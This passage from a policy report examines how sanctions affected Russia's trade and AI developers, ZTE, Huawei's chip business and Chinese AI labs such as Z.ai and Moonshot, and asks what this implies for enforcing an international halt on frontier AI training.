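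Evidence on the Gulf is much weaker. On the day of Biden's order, the deputy Treasury secretary said that major banks in the United Arab Emirates, as in China and Turkey, had already largely tried to avoid breaching sanctions (The Moscow Times, *US to target banks that help Russian war in Ukraine*, 2023). Some Emirati banks closed Russian customers' accounts, but the country's published trade data are too patchy to show how much trade stopped.

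The decline in Chinese exports was mostly temporary. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Russia's imports from China over roughly the first half of 2024 were only about 1 per cent lower than a year earlier. For the whole of 2024, Chinese exports to Russia were about 4 per cent higher than in 2023. In *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*, Aris (2024) cites a finding by the Warsaw research centre OSW that payment problems mainly hurt small and medium-sized companies. Large Chinese and Russian companies found workarounds within a few months. Banking sources said that payments in "priority areas" still ran smoothly, and Russian oil and grain exporters reported no trouble getting paid.

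Even the temporary decline may not be entirely due to the order. Re:Russia (2024) found that Russian imports began to fall at the end of 2023 and recovered from mid-2024, but that they largely followed the exchange rate. A weak rouble makes foreign goods more expensive, so some importers would have bought less anyway. The sudden refusals by Turkish and Chinese banks are stronger evidence of the order's effect, because a weak rouble gives a bank no reason to reject a customer who can pay.

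The best customs studies end too early to settle whether threatening foreign banks reduced Russia's imports further. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) matched hand-collected records of every Western export ban with Russian customs data. They compared imports of each product from countries that had banned its sale with imports that no ban covered, before and after the invasion. The banned imports fell by 55 per cent, but Russia replaced some of them from other countries, which reduced the net fall to 27 per cent by the end of 2023. These figures measure the effects of trade bans before foreign banks faced a serious threat.

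Comprehensive Russian customs data end in 2023, so the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026) tracks war-related goods through exports reported by Russia's trading partners. These figures miss goods that traders divert on the way. In *Lost in transit*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) found that goods bound for Russia's neighbours had entered Russia in transit and never appeared in the neighbours' import records. They also found signs that traders had labelled banned goods as similar permitted ones. A fall in reported exports after the order could therefore partly reflect a shift to better-hidden routes.

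### How traders adapted

Russian importers turned to small regional banks near the Chinese border, which had little American business to lose. The Moscow Times (2024), citing Reuters, reported that this would let Russia avoid US attention for a time. Bank of Kunlun had played a similar role in Iran's trade. The US Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025. The EU sanctioned two small Chinese banks that July, and China retaliated.

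Other payments went through intermediaries in third countries, who took a commission. Some exporters left their earnings abroad so that importers could use them to pay suppliers. Companies also used cryptocurrencies and informal networks. By late 2024, roubles and the currencies of countries that Russia considers friendly accounted for an estimated 81.9 per cent of Russia's foreign trade, according to bne IntelliNews' *Economic warfare and the rise of Russia's shadow finance*.

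These methods cost money. Between 2021 and 2024, the prices Chinese suppliers charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by almost 90 per cent, while buyers in other countries paid about 9 per cent more for the same kinds of goods. Russia could afford this for drone parts and machine tools. A similar mark-up on an entire $38 billion AI data centre would add more than $30 billion to its cost.

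Ribakova (2025), an economist who testified to a US congressional commission, said that the threat of secondary sanctions had significantly hindered payments and even trade between Russia and China. KSE (2025) judges such measures highly effective in third countries. Both are right about the effect on banks, but the trade figures suggest delays and higher prices much more than a lasting loss of supply. The payment problems have persisted. In June 2026, Ma's *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* described Chinese banks still tightening their checks and sending transactions through intermediaries.

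Washington never cut off a large Chinese bank. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?*, said many companies around the world had defied the threats, but asked whether Washington wanted to strain its relations with China or the Emirates. American companies need the large Chinese banks to pay Chinese factories. The threat also became less credible in 2025, when the new Trump administration paused new sanctions on Russia for months, which the minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees criticized in *Dropping the Baton* (2025).

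### Rosneft and Lukoil

The pause ended on 22 October 2025, when the Treasury froze the American assets of Rosneft and Lukoil and threatened foreign banks and buyers that dealt with them. The two companies, Russia's largest oil producers, accounted for about half of its output. Indian refiners cut their purchases over the winter, and the discount on Russian crude widened. In January 2026 the Russian budget received half as much oil and gas revenue as a year before. Lower world prices and a stronger rouble explain part of that fall, but the timing and the wider discount suggest that the sanctions also did real damage.

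Then the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Washington suspended part of the sanctions for several months because it needed Russian oil on the market. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said in BlackSeaNews' *США відновили санкції щодо «Роснефти» та «Лукойлу»* that the last easing lapsed on 16 June. In October the United States extended a separate waiver for Lukoil until 2027, according to Euronews' *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil* (2026).

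By then Russia was earning more than it had before the two companies were listed. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) puts its fossil fuel export earnings at €754 million a day that month, the most since December 2022. China and India both spent record monthly sums on these exports. In November, Britain announced that it now had sanctions on all of Russia's top ten oil producers (Vivdych, 2026, *UK blacklists Slavneft and says it now sanctions all ten*). Yet tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and its partner countries carried 37 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in October. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced price cap of $30 a barrel on crude, with lower caps on fuels, would have cut that month's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter.

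The sanctions still took some of the gain. BOFIT puts the average discount on Russian crude over the past year at about $20 a barrel. If Russia exports about 5 million barrels a day, the discount costs it around $36 billion a year, nearly the price of the one-gigawatt data centre. (Some of that money goes to traders with Russian owners, so the country's true loss is smaller.)

Ukrainian drones may have done more than sanctions to reduce the volume of oil Russia sells. The port of Tuapse, once the fourth-largest for Russian oil products, has loaded none since August 2026. In April the Russian forecasting centre CMAKP nearly halved its growth forecast for 2026, and The Moscow Times (2026) linked the cut to the strikes on export terminals. Neither the strikes nor the sanctions had ended the war by the autumn of 2026, a year after the listings.

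### Russian AI developers

Russia's two main AI developers, Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, lost their normal supply of chips within weeks of the invasion. The United States restricted exports of advanced technology in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped its sales to Russia in March. Yandex's three supercomputers from 2021 contained 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips, about as powerful as 1,200 of the H800s in the earlier example. At the same 25 per cent utilisation, they could finish a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about six weeks, but a run of 10^26 would take almost eleven years. Smugglers replaced part of the lost supply. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped about 1,100 advanced Dell servers to Russia for some $300 million between April and August that year, when banks were supposedly most afraid of the US Treasury. At eight chips a server,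 that is more than twice as many chips as Yandex's supercomputers contained.

The effects of sanctions on staff and capital are harder to judge. By the government's count, about 100,000 computing specialists, a tenth of the total, left Russia in 2022, but many were fleeing the war and the draft. Sberbank lost Western investors but still made a profit of about $17 billion in 2024, so a shortage of chips probably limited its AI work more than a shortage of money did. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 for about $5 billion and kept some foreign operations and around 1,300 staff. Renamed Nebius, it raised $700 million from investors including Nvidia, and in 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17 billion to supply Microsoft with AI computing. The contrast between Nebius and the Russian business gives some idea of the value of access to Western chips and finance, although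 the two also differ in other ways, such as their markets.

Russian models are useful but well behind the leading American and Chinese ones. Yandex built its YandexGPT 5 Pro of early 2025 on a free Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen. Sberbank said that year that its GigaChat 2 Max matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already almost a year old, and it released a much larger model that November. Leading American and Chinese developers have since moved far ahead of GPT-4o, and neither Russian company appears to have caught up. Russia trailed both countries before 2022 and spent less, so sanctions explain only part of the gap. Free Chinese models narrow the gap. A halt regime would have to stop developers from publishing such models as well as stop companies from selling chips.

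### Slow pressure or failure?

Those who think the sanctions are working point to Russia's shrinking options. Simola (2026) argues in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that they have limited the money and technology available for the war, and that governments could still tighten them. The liquid part of Russia's National Wealth Fund, its main savings for hard times, was down to 1.7 per cent of GDP at the end of August 2026. CEPA considers Russia's economic slowdown structural, because a normal pause would not last two years or combine weak investment with persistent inflation. BOFIT warns that further increases in war spending could eventually cause a severe crisis, while cutting other spending would make ordinary Russians feel the burden of the war.

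The sceptics can answer that Russia has sustained a huge war for almost five years, with unemployment at 2.2 per cent and record income from crude oil shipped by sea. Predictions of collapse have also proved wrong. bne IntelliNews called a recession in 2026 highly likely, but the economy grew slightly.

Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. Sanctions have reduced Russia's capacity. Its companies pay more for parts, it sells oil at a discount, and its AI developers lack chips. Without sanctions, Russia would probably have a larger and better-equipped army. But it is hard to say how much of the present strain sanctions caused, because war spending drives much of the inflation that keeps interest rates high, and the Ukrainian strikes add to the strain.

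Sceptics have much the better case on whether sanctions influenced Putin's decision to fight. The threat of sanctions did not deter him, and he kept fighting after the freeze of $300 billion in reserves and through the worst of the payment crisis and the fall in oil income. Defenders of sanctions reply that governments never applied them at full strength. That is true, but governments held back because they feared higher oil prices and a break with China, and those enforcing a halt would have similar fears about sanctioning a large economy. BOFIT finds no sign that Russia faces an immediate crisis, and concludes that its government appears willing to accept the economic damage for now.

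## Huawei and ZTE: cutting off a single company

A government can spread the losses from sanctions across a whole economy, as Russia's has done, but a company that loses its suppliers may have nothing to sell within weeks. The United States has tried to cut off ZTE and Huawei, China's two largest makers of telecoms equipment. In 2018 ZTE halted its main operations within a month of being cut off, and it accepted American terms that summer. Huawei never settled. It lost more than a quarter of its revenue and took years to win most of it back, but it now makes the AI chips that China hopes will replace Nvidia's.

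### ZTE's ninety days

ZTE had shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea for years and hidden this from investigators. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of export rules and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department suspended $300 million of that sum, along with a seven-year ban on exports to ZTE, provided that ZTE broke no more rules and told the truth.

ZTE had assured the US Commerce Department that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees. When the department asked for records in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid almost all of these employees their bonuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the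 Company" just to avoid reprimanding staff. The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, replied that ZTE had taken unwise risks throughout the investigation.

The threat did not deter ZTE, although it knew exactly what the penalty was and thought it would be fatal. Presumably it did not expect anyone to check, so in the bank's calculation described earlier, *p* must have looked close to zero even though *L* was the whole company.

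The bureau activated the ban, a denial order, on 15 April 2018. It forbade anyone to supply ZTE with items covered by US export rules. It also stopped updates and patches for networks and phones already in use (Wiley, *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*). On 9 May ZTE told investors that its main operating activities "have ceased" (Meyer 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). American companies supplied only 25 to 30 per cent of its components, worth about $2.6 billion a year (Fortune 2017), but these included processors, which every phone needs, so losing them stopped nearly all production.

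President Xi Jinping appealed to President Trump, who announced on 13 May that the two were working on a way to get ZTE back into business. Benton's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE* recounts that they had a deal by 7 June. ZTE paid a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted American compliance monitors for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it. Reuters (2018) reported that ZTE lost 7.8 billion yuan in the first half of the year and that its revenue fell by 27 per cent.

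ZTE had no substitute for the American parts, and it could meet Washington's demands for money, new managers and supervision. It did not have to give up any line of business that mattered to the Chinese state. Beijing also wanted a settlement. Lifting the ban was one of its main requests in trade talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018). ZTE could also expect American suppliers to resume deliveries at once because, unlike Iran's bankers, they had wanted to keep the business all along.

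Critics in Congress thought Trump had given up a law-enforcement penalty in exchange for a trade concession. Benton's *Trump administration takes major step to help Chinese firm ZTE* supports part of the charge. It describes the rescue as an attempt to win concessions from Beijing, in talks that then faltered. The Senate passed a bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision. Members of a halt regime would face the same temptation if they could lift a laboratory's penalty in exchange for lower tariffs.

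Even so, the United States got inspectors into a company whose home state had signed no agreement to admit them, and a halt regime would badly want that kind of access. The monitors answer to the Commerce Department and check ZTE's compliance in real time, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The threat of another ban keeps them there. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). The United States still had that power seven years later. In December 2025 ZTE still bought chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD, and American officials were examining whether old bribery allegations put it in breach of the 2018 agreement, according to Freifeld and Lynch's *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*.

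The settlement was not meant to keep ZTE out of AI, and it did not. Servers, data-centre equipment and other computing products made up 38 per cent of ZTE's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026). One of its cabinets holds 128 AI processors.

### What the 2019 listing left open

The United States added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and 46 more affiliates that August. Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) explains that the Commerce Department would normally refuse suppliers' licence applications.

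On paper this was nearly as severe as ZTE's ban, but it left out much of what Huawei bought. US rules generally applied to a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts and software made up more than 25 per cent of its value. Micron and Intel found within weeks that they could lawfully ship some chips from factories abroad. More importantly, Huawei designed its own phone processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. TSMC concluded that these chips fell below the threshold and kept supplying them.

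Four days after the listing, the Commerce Department itself also eased the restrictions by issuing a temporary general licence that allowed some trade for 90 days. It did this mainly to protect Huawei's customers, including small rural phone companies in the United States whose networks used Huawei equipment, and owners of existing Huawei phones who needed software updates. The department kept extending the licence until August 2020.

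Huawei used the time to stockpile, and its inventories grew by nearly three-quarters in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan. Its revenue still rose by 19 per cent that year. The listing hurt sales outside China because Huawei's new phones could no longer come with Google's apps, but Chinese buyers had never had those apps, and many bought Huawei out of patriotism.

### Closing the route to TSMC

In May 2020 the Commerce Department began to close this gap by changing the foreign direct product rule. A foreign factory now needed a licence to make a chip to Huawei's design if it used certain American software or machines, whatever the share of American parts in the chip. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, but it could finish chips already in production and deliver them until 14 September.

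The change covered only chips that Huawei designed, so Huawei could still buy the ready-made processors that companies such as MediaTek of Taiwan sold to everyone else. In August the department extended the rule to any chip made with the listed American technology, whoever had designed it, if Huawei was a party to the sale. This closed Huawei's legal route to nearly all advanced chips, 15 months after the listing.

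Huawei accounted for about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, so defying the United States would have endangered the rest of its revenue as well. Complying cost TSMC almost nothing. Apple, AMD and others took the capacity that Huawei had left, and TSMC's revenue grew by a quarter in 2020. A chipmaker with a waiting list can replace a sanctioned customer, so it has much less reason to resist sanctions than a bank that cannot replace a closed account. This would help a halt regime for as long as AI chips stayed scarce.

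The department then let some trade resume through licences. In the six months from November 2020, it approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers. Companies do not always use the full value of a licence, but this was far more than the roughly $11 billion Huawei spent with American suppliers in 2018. Qualcomm could sell Huawei processors for 4G phones but not for 5G ones, and Intel could sell it laptop processors. Supporters argued that selling older products did no harm and earned money for American research. The department largely stopped granting new licences in early 2023. It revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's in May 2024, a few weeks after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel chip for AI tasks, and by then Huawei had had almost four years to find alternatives.

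### HSBC and the case against Meng Wanzhou

American prosecutors had been pursuing Huawei through its bank, HSBC. On 1 December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and its founder's daughter, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States, which had charged her with defrauding the bank.

News reports in 2012 and 2013 had linked Huawei to Skycom, a Hong Kong company that offered American computer equipment to an Iranian phone operator. HSBC, which handled payments for both companies, asked for an explanation. In August 2013 Meng met an HSBC executive in a Hong Kong restaurant and presented slides that described Skycom as a business partner, although Huawei controlled it. Between 2010 and 2014 Skycom made about $100 million in dollar payments through HSBC that cleared in the United States, some of them for its work in Iran.

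Prosecutors would have found it difficult to charge a Chinese executive for selling equipment from Hong Kong to Iran. Charging the executive with lying to a bank about the sales was easier, because the lie exposed HSBC to American penalties and the payments passed through New York. HSBC also had a strong reason to cooperate, because it had paid $1.9 billion in 2012 over money laundering and sanctions breaches, and prosecutors could revive that case until the end of 2017. During this period, HSBC reviewed its dealings with Huawei and gave the findings to the Justice Department. The bank said it was answering formal requests.

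Meng spent almost three years under house arrest in Vancouver while she fought extradition. In September 2021 she accepted an agreement in which she admitted making untrue statements to HSBC but did not plead guilty, and she flew home the same day. China released two Canadians it had detained nine days after her arrest.

Banks are useful sources of evidence because they must ask customers who owns them and what a payment is for, and they keep the answers. A laboratory that bought chips through a front company would have to tell its bank the truth or lie in writing. But five years passed between the slides and the arrest, which is longer than many training efforts would need. The evidence also depended on HSBC's exposure to American law, and Bank of Kunlun would have been very unlikely to volunteer its files. In China, where HSBC makes much of its profit, the *People's Daily* accused it of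 framing Huawei, which the bank denied. Banks that expect such treatment may prefer to drop a suspicious customer early and learn as little as possible.

### Huawei's accounts

The table's annual figures come from Huawei's annual reports through 2025 (Huawei, 2026). The figures for the latest half-year come from Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026). All sums are in billions of yuan.

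| | Revenue | Net profit | Research and development | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 59 | 102 | Meng's arrest |
| 2019 | 859 | 63 | 132 | Entity List; stockpiling |
| 2020 | 891 | 65 | 142 | TSMC stops deliveries; Huawei sells Honor |
| 2021 | 637 | 114 | 143 | Phone sales collapse |
| 2022 | 642 | 36 | 162 | Stocks of advanced chips run down |
| 2023 | 704 | 87 | 165 | Phone with a Chinese 7-nanometre chip |
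| 2024 | 862 | 63 | 180 | US revokes Intel's and Qualcomm's licences |
| 2025 | 881 | 68 | 192 | Phone sales lead the Chinese market |
| First half of 2026 | 468 | 24 | 121 | Profit down 36 per cent |

Huawei's phone business suffered most of the damage. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. It had sold its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020 so that Honor could buy chips again. Revenue from consumer products halved in 2021, but Huawei made a record profit that year because of the proceeds from selling Honor and other assets. The network business, which needs fewer and less advanced chips, held up and kept the company solvent.

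If Huawei's revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, the company would have taken in about 730 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more over the following five years. This estimate is crude because it counts Honor's sales as lost, although they continued under another owner, but it also assumes no growth, when Huawei had been growing by almost a fifth a year.

Huawei's revenue in 2025 was still slightly below its 2020 peak. *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* (Zhang, 2026) put that year's growth at 2.2 per cent, after 22 per cent in 2024. Huawei also spends a larger share of its revenue on research, up from 14 per cent in 2018 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, partly because it now has to develop things it used to buy. Rising memory chip prices have cut its profits too, but they have also hurt phone makers that face no sanctions.

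### The phone of 2023

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale in August 2023 without announcing what was in it. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, with more transistors in the same area. The United States had put SMIC on its Entity List in 2020, and the Netherlands had never let ASML sell it extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC made the processor with older Dutch machines by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips than using extreme-ultraviolet machines.

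The chip was an achievement but also a step backwards, because TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 processor at 5 nanometres. Apple moved to 3 nanometres a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro appeared. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she had no evidence that China could make chips like Huawei's in large numbers. Huawei evidently made enough to recover in China. Its phone sales grew in the third quarter of 2026 while the Chinese market shrank by 15.4 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

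SMIC could do this because the sanctions on Huawei came before comparable controls on chip-making machines. While Washington focused on Huawei, SMIC had years to buy Dutch and American equipment. A halt regime would repeat this mistake if it sanctioned a laboratory but ignored the companies that supply its suppliers.

### Ascend against Nvidia

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend AI processors, and it unknowingly made many more after the 2020 rules cut Huawei off from it. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered chips from TSMC that turned up inside Huawei's products. TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the chips.

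Huawei's current generation is the Ascend 950, which performs 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, a format developers often use to train and run models, according to specifications Huawei published in 2025. Nvidia's H200, from 2024, performs about twice as many, and its B200 four and a half times as many. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the Ascend 960 will double the 950's computing power. *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) reported that Huawei has brought one version of the 960 forward to early 2027. The 960 would still be less than half as fast as a B200.

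Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system of 2025 joins 384 Ascends and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack by about 70 per cent, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses around four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power stations, so it can tolerate this. Huawei says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 chips.

Making enough chips is a harder problem. SMIC has too few suitable machines, and US controls have cut Huawei off from the newest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei designs its own memory for the Ascend 950, but has said little about how much it can produce. The Straits Times reported that Huawei could not meet demand and had raised the price of one version, the 950DT, by 60 per cent. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, forecast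 that Huawei's total output of AI chips would have about 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Huawei looks stronger when judged by sales in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also described Nvidia in retreat. But Huawei's lead is easier to achieve because Chinese customers are not allowed to buy Nvidia's best chips. Leading Chinese laboratories still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run them.

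For a halt regime, Huawei's total computing power matters more than its gap with Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in one data centre. On paper, these equal about 80,000 of the H800s in the earlier example. At the same utilisation, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in two months and a run at MIRI's limit in under a day. Seven years of restrictions have kept Huawei far behind Nvidia, but it can still supply enough chips to far exceed that limit.

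### The effect on Chinese policy

Washington gave Huawei no clear way off the list. The stated reasons included the Iranian business, which a settlement might have resolved, but American officials mainly feared that Beijing could use Huawei's networks to spy or cause disruption. No fine or change of managers could have removed that fear. Trump added to the uncertainty in 2019 by suggesting that he might include Huawei in a trade deal. Huawei concluded that it had to do without American technology, and it had the money and engineers to try.

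The restrictions changed the policy of at least one government, Britain's. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the equipment in parts of its 5G networks. In July it banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by 2027. Its security officials explained that the new American rule would force Huawei to use unfamiliar components that they could not vouch for. China did not retreat from any policy that had worried Washington, and it put more effort into replacing foreign chips.

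People have long disagreed about whether it would have done so anyway. Defenders of the restrictions argue that the United States lost nothing by withholding technology that China already meant to replace. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, aimed to make 70 per cent of core components at home within ten years. Huawei had founded HiSilicon in 2004 and announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the listing.

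Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees. In 2025 he called the export controls "a failure", arguing that they had given Chinese rivals both the motivation and the government support to develop faster. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but the history partly supports his argument. Before 2019 the state could pay for chip factories but could not make good companies buy from them, and Huawei preferred TSMC. The restrictions forced Huawei, China's best chip designer, to work with SMIC, lend it engineers and accept its defects. State funding also grew, with a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The American chip industry's trade association estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving $30 billion in state support for a network of its own factories.

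So the subsidies would probably have come anyway, perhaps in smaller amounts, but the captive customer would not have come nearly as soon. Neither side can prove how much this sped things up, because nobody knows what Huawei would have built with uninterrupted access to TSMC. It might well be selling better AI chips than it does now, and far more of them.

Huawei survived on sales of its network equipment rather than on state money. Those sales allowed it to spend about 1.1 trillion yuan (roughly $160 billion) of its own on research between 2019 and 2025. A laboratory that sells only AI, and loses money on it, would have no such income. Unless its government funded it, it would be in ZTE's position. But ZTE could satisfy Washington and stay in business, while a halt regime would require the laboratory to give up its only product. A cloud company that rents computing to such a laboratory could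 comply more easily, because it could drop that customer and keep the rest.

Huawei is now looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt. If China joined a halt, it could order Huawei not to sell to non-members. If China stayed out, a non-member could buy AI chips from Huawei, which has already lost most of what a US blacklisting can take away.

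## Chinese AI developers and the firms that rent them computing power

American pressure on Chinese AI companies in 2025 and 2026 is the closest there has been to a real test of sanctions against frontier AI projects. The United States is seeking commercial and military advantage. It is not planning a halt, and its own companies keep training more powerful models, so China would gain no safety by telling its laboratories to stop. The case can show what a laboratory loses in money, chips and time under such pressure, but not how a government would respond to a demand to halt, because nobody has made one.

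Washington has mostly threatened the developers themselves and has lately acted against the companies that rent them chips.

| Date | Target | Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Z.ai, a developer in Beijing | Entity List | In force |
| 2025, reported June 2026 | DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies | Approval for the Entity List | Commerce was withholding it in June |
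| April 2026 | Companies that copy American models | White House memo | A warning |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, a developer in Beijing | Treasury threat of sanctions | No sanction apparent |
| October 2026 | A start-up and its venture-capital backers | Asset freeze and banking bans | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | Data centres with large Chinese customers | Licensing rule for chips | In force, with 90 days for existing providers |
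| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed, a computing provider, and an Alibaba subsidiary | Entity List | In force; Alibaba disputes it |

### Z.ai after its listing

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. The Commerce Department added the company and several subsidiaries to its Entity List in January 2025, accusing Z.ai of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis.

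The company depended on investors to stay in business, because in 2024 it lost almost 3 billion yuan on revenue of about 312 million. But an Entity List entry doesn't freeze a company's money or forbid anyone to invest in it. In March 2025 state-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million). The company's Hong Kong share sale in January 2026 raised about $560 million more, and by late February the shares were trading at over five times the offer price.

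The listing did not cut off Z.ai's access to computing power either. The company rents most of the computing power it uses, and spent about 1.5 billion yuan on computing services in 2024. A Chinese cloud company that already owns Nvidia chips can rent time on them to Z.ai without exporting anything. Z.ai also adapted its models to run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

Its models kept coming. GLM-4.5 appeared in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September, GLM-4.7 in December and GLM-5 in February 2026. The usual estimate of a training run's size is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that is active at one time, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens:

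6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations

That is about 1.5 times the figure for GLM-4.5 and nearly seven times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. It would cost around $15 million, assuming the same chip, utilisation and rent as for the earlier hypothetical run of 10^26 operations. Z.ai raised more than thirty times that amount in Hong Kong.

Demand outgrew Z.ai's computing power, so in January 2026 the company cut daily sales of its subscription for programmers to a fifth of their previous level, and in February it raised the price by at least 30 per cent. Unlike ZTE, which had nothing to sell, Z.ai had more customers than it could serve. Some of the demand came from the United States, where the chip company Cerebras offered GLM-4.6 to its own customers, as the listing allowed.

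The listing had little visible effect on Z.ai. It added almost nothing to the chip controls that already applied to every company in China, and it did not restrict funding, which Z.ai needed most.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers object when a rival secretly does it with theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot.

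If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion, about 900 times as many, so distillation on this scale cannot replace the bulk of training. It can help in the last stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, and it can spare them much of the costly experimentation needed to find good examples. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's mid-range model at the time, the 17 billion tokens would have cost about $255,000, which dozens of small accounts could pay without any bank noticing.

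In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused companies, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers and to look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which is pending in Congress, would give the government a specific legal basis for penalties.

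In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for such conduct "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation", which produces the small, cheap models that many American companies use. The administration considers distillation theft when it is covert and very large, or when it relies on fraudulent accounts.

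Anthropic is well placed to detect suspicious accounts because it can see its own traffic, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. The published evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers collected answers from American models in bulk, but it doesn't show how much worse Kimi would be without them.

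### Why Washington held back

No American sanction on Moonshot appears to have followed by early December 2026. In 2025 a committee of officials from five departments approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department did not publish the entries. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) relays a Reuters report from June that the department wanted to avoid raising trade tensions. One source told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. By June the department had gone eight months without adding anyone to the list, which Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest gap in more than a decade.

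China controls minerals that American makers of weapons, cars and chips cannot easily buy elsewhere, and it showed in 2025 that it would restrict them. Its government welcomed the reported US delay in blacklisting DeepSeek without conceding anything. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted experts who saw the delay as a positive signal, while a foreign ministry spokesman urged Washington to stop politicising trade and technology.

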